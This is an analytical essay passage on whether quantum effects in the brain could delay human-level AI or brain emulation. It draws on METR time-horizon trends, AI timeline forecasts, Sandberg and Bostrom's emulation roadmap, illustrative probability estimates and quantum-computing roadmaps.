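Many forecasters extend a measured trend without assuming anything about the brain. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that METR's 50% time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, after 7.4 doublings, in mid-2028. METR's confidence interval for the starting point, 5 to 66 hours, gives a range from late 2027 to about the end of 2028.

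This calculation doesn't use the number of operations a neuron performs. A quantum mind theory affects it only if the theory predicts that the trend will break, and different quantum advantages would break the trend in different ways.

Suppose a classical computer needs 2ⁿ steps for a mental task of size *n*, while the brain's quantum algorithm needs only a polynomial number. If computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, the largest *n* a classical AI could handle would rise by only about 1.3 a year. Exponential growth in hardware would produce linear progress, which would look almost flat beside the current trend. If the brain's advantage were quadratic, like that of Grover's algorithm, a task that took the brain *k* quantum steps would take a classical machine about *k*² steps. The largest *k* the machine could match would still grow exponentially, but would take twice as long to double as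 computing power does.

A slowdown in AI progress alone wouldn't confirm the theory, since it could have ordinary causes. A convincing prediction would have to specify the tasks on which progress will stall and allow for better classical algorithms, which can improve results without more computing power.

David Pearce's claim about tasks that require solving the binding problem comes closest to predicting a plateau. A page on the website of BLTC Research, which Pearce founded, criticises Tegmark for comparing thoughts to waves on an ocean. It argues that Tegmark doesn't explain how separate classical neurons could produce the experience of a single, unified scene.

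This argument is about experience, and a forecaster can't use it to predict which abilities AI will lack. Classical AI systems already combine colour, shape and position well enough to solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. Pearce can say they do this without unified experience, but then his theory no longer predicts that they will fail.

Current AI forecasts differ widely, even without considering quantum theories of the brain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which must meet a stricter definition, in October 2032.

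Other forecasters expect progress to take much longer. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster chose 2047. The institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

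Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is sceptical for a different reason. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence. The alternatives he proposes learn to predict how the world will change, and they also run on classical computers. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to take a long time to match human intelligence, or think today's methods will fail, without believing that the brain relies on quantum effects.

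### Forecasts of brain emulation

Quantum processing in the brain would affect brain emulation more than any other route to human-level AI, because an emulation has to reproduce whatever mechanism the brain uses. In their roadmap for brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom propose to scan a preserved brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of its neurons and connections, and run the model on a large computer.

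"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists complications that might make it harder to emulate a brain on a computer, and rates each by how likely it is to matter and how much trouble it would cause. It rates the need for quantum computation "very unlikely" but the resulting problems "profound", because emulation would then require a quantum computer and the scanning methods under discussion at the time would not work. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry, and no mental phenomenon that classical computation seemed unable to explain. They thought emulation would still be possible with the right quantum hardware even if quantum mind theories were true.

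The brain contains an estimated 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored one qubit and all of them could be entangled, a classical emulator would need about 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits. If entanglement stayed inside each neuron, the emulation would need 10¹¹ linked quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each.

However, the measurements listed in the paper give a number far below 10¹⁶. The paper assumes 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre of cross-section, an average length of 769 micrometres, and neurons that fill a thirtieth of the brain. In a brain of 1.4 litres, this gives about 4 × 10¹¹ microtubules, or roughly four per neuron. If each microtubule were one qubit and entanglement stayed inside neurons, 16 amplitudes would describe each neuron, and storing them for the whole brain would take about 26 terabytes. But if every tubulin were a qubit, as in Orch OR, each neuron would have a billion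 qubits, and storing the amplitudes of even one neuron would be impossible. The difficulty of emulation therefore depends on what the qubits are and how far their entanglement extends, and no experiment has settled either.

Scanning may be less of an obstacle than the roadmap suggests. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and slicing up a preserved brain would destroy any quantum states in it. But Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people have recovered after cold-water near-drownings that temporarily stopped their brain activity, so memories and personality must survive in the brain's structure. Quantum states that last a day at most also couldn't store childhood memories. A scanner might therefore need to record only the structures that create the quantum states, and the emulation could create new ones once it was running.

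Brain emulation was already expected to need a lot of computation. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was between 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough to model individual neurons firing, and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which would include their chemistry. The top of the workshop's range is close to Hameroff's figure, so participants already thought emulation might need a comparable amount of computation, without assuming that microtubules compute.

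The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reassesses the field in three areas, which are recording neural activity, mapping the connections between neurons, and building models from the results. All three remain far from complete for a human brain. Quantum processing would add a fourth problem, but it might not delay the first human emulation unless it took longer to solve than the others.

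### How likely a delay is

A quantum brain would delay human-level AI on classical computers only if three things were true. The brain must use quantum computation for cognition, human-level performance must depend on the resulting speedup, and no affordable classical workaround must exist. The probability of a delay is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃,

where *p*₂ assumes that the first condition holds, and *p*₃ assumes that the first two do. The inputs below are illustrations, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

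| View | Brain uses quantum computation (*p*₁) | Speedup needed (*p*₂) | No affordable workaround (*p*₃) | Chance of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Sympathetic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

The first input, *p*₁, affects the result most because people disagree about it most. With the other two at their intermediate values, raising *p*₁ from 1% to 50% raises the chance of delay fiftyfold, from 0.06% to 3%. Moving *p*₂ across its range changes the result only fivefold, and moving *p*₃ across its range changes it by a factor of only 2.5.

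Most specialists would choose a low value for *p*₁. Sandberg and Bostrom say that practically all neuroscientists regard neural activity as classical, and *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* concludes that quantum-enhanced cognition is very unlikely in biological brains. Even if researchers proved that neurons run quantum algorithms, the intermediate estimate would rise from 0.3% to only 6%, as long as the other inputs stayed the same.

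An elaborate quantum computer in the brain would probably have evolved because it did something useful, so finding one should also raise *p*₂. Finding a brief entangled state with no known function should hardly change it. Progress in AI lowers *p*₂, as classical systems match people at more tasks. The definition of human-level AI also matters. A quantum advantage in one unusual skill could delay AI that matches people at everything, but not AI that matches them at most tasks.

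For someone who doubts quantum mind theories, the quantum possibility changes Carlsmith's conclusion very little. If there is a 10% chance that a classical brain needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, and a separate 0.3% chance that quantum computation puts the requirement out of reach, the chance of at least one being true is about 10.3%. With the sympathetic inputs, it is about 21%, so someone who takes quantum mind theories seriously should widen the estimate considerably.

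Penrose's noncomputability claim needs its own calculation, which would combine the chance that the brain uses noncomputable physics with the chance that human-level performance depends on it. Quantum computers wouldn't end a delay caused by noncomputable physics, and nobody has a sound basis for predicting when the new physics that might end it will be discovered.

### Waiting for suitable quantum computers

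If AI did need a quantum speedup, the delay would last from when it would otherwise have reached human level until suitable quantum computers were available. Today's quantum computers are small. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. Quantinuum launched Helios, which has 98 qubits, in November 2025 and reported combining them into 48 error-corrected qubits.

In its June 2025 roadmap, IBM plans a machine called Starling for 2029 that would have 200 error-corrected qubits and run 100 million operations. Its successor, Blue Jay, is planned for 2033 and should have 2,000 such qubits and run a billion operations. If the number of error-corrected qubits kept growing tenfold every four years, it would reach the following levels.

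| What the AI would need | Error-corrected qubits | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| A memory-saving method for classifying data | Fewer than 60 | Before 2029 |
| One neuron, in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate | 130,000 | 2040 |
| A whole brain, in the same estimate | 10¹⁶ | 2084 |

The last date comes from extending a plan for two machines by half a century, so it is only a rough indication of the size of the gap. A quantum computer would also need to run enough operations. If each of the billion tubulins in Orch OR's half-second superposition switched 10⁷ times a second, together they would perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations before collapsing, five million times as many as Blue Jay should be able to run.

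If researchers knew which problem the brain's quantum algorithm solved, a classical AI could send only that problem to a quantum computer and do everything else itself. A few hundred good qubits might be enough, and the delay to human-level AI could be short or even zero. The delay would be longest if researchers knew that the brain had a quantum advantage but not what the algorithm was.

With the intermediate inputs and a wait of 40 years, the average delay is 0.003 × 40 = 0.12 years, or about six weeks. Adding six weeks to a forecast would be misleading, though. The average combines a 99.7% chance of no delay with a 0.3% chance of a 40-year delay, so the most likely date does not change.

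In an online discussion of his 2015 post, Dettmers said he saw quantum computing as the most likely route to AGI, even though, as far as he knew, the brain gets no large computational benefit from it. He reasoned that no classical computer would ever pack as much computation into a small space as the brain does on 20 watts, because silicon chips that dense would overheat. He also considered building a brain from biological parts implausible.

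Dettmers's argument could be right even if every neuron is classical, so evidence against quantum mind theories doesn't weaken it. But it assumes that AI needs something close to the brain's computing density. A data centre can spread its chips over several buildings and use millions of times as much power as a brain, which makes AI more expensive but doesn't limit what it can do in the same way. Dettmers remains sceptical. In his December 2025 post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he again argues from the physical limits of computing hardware.
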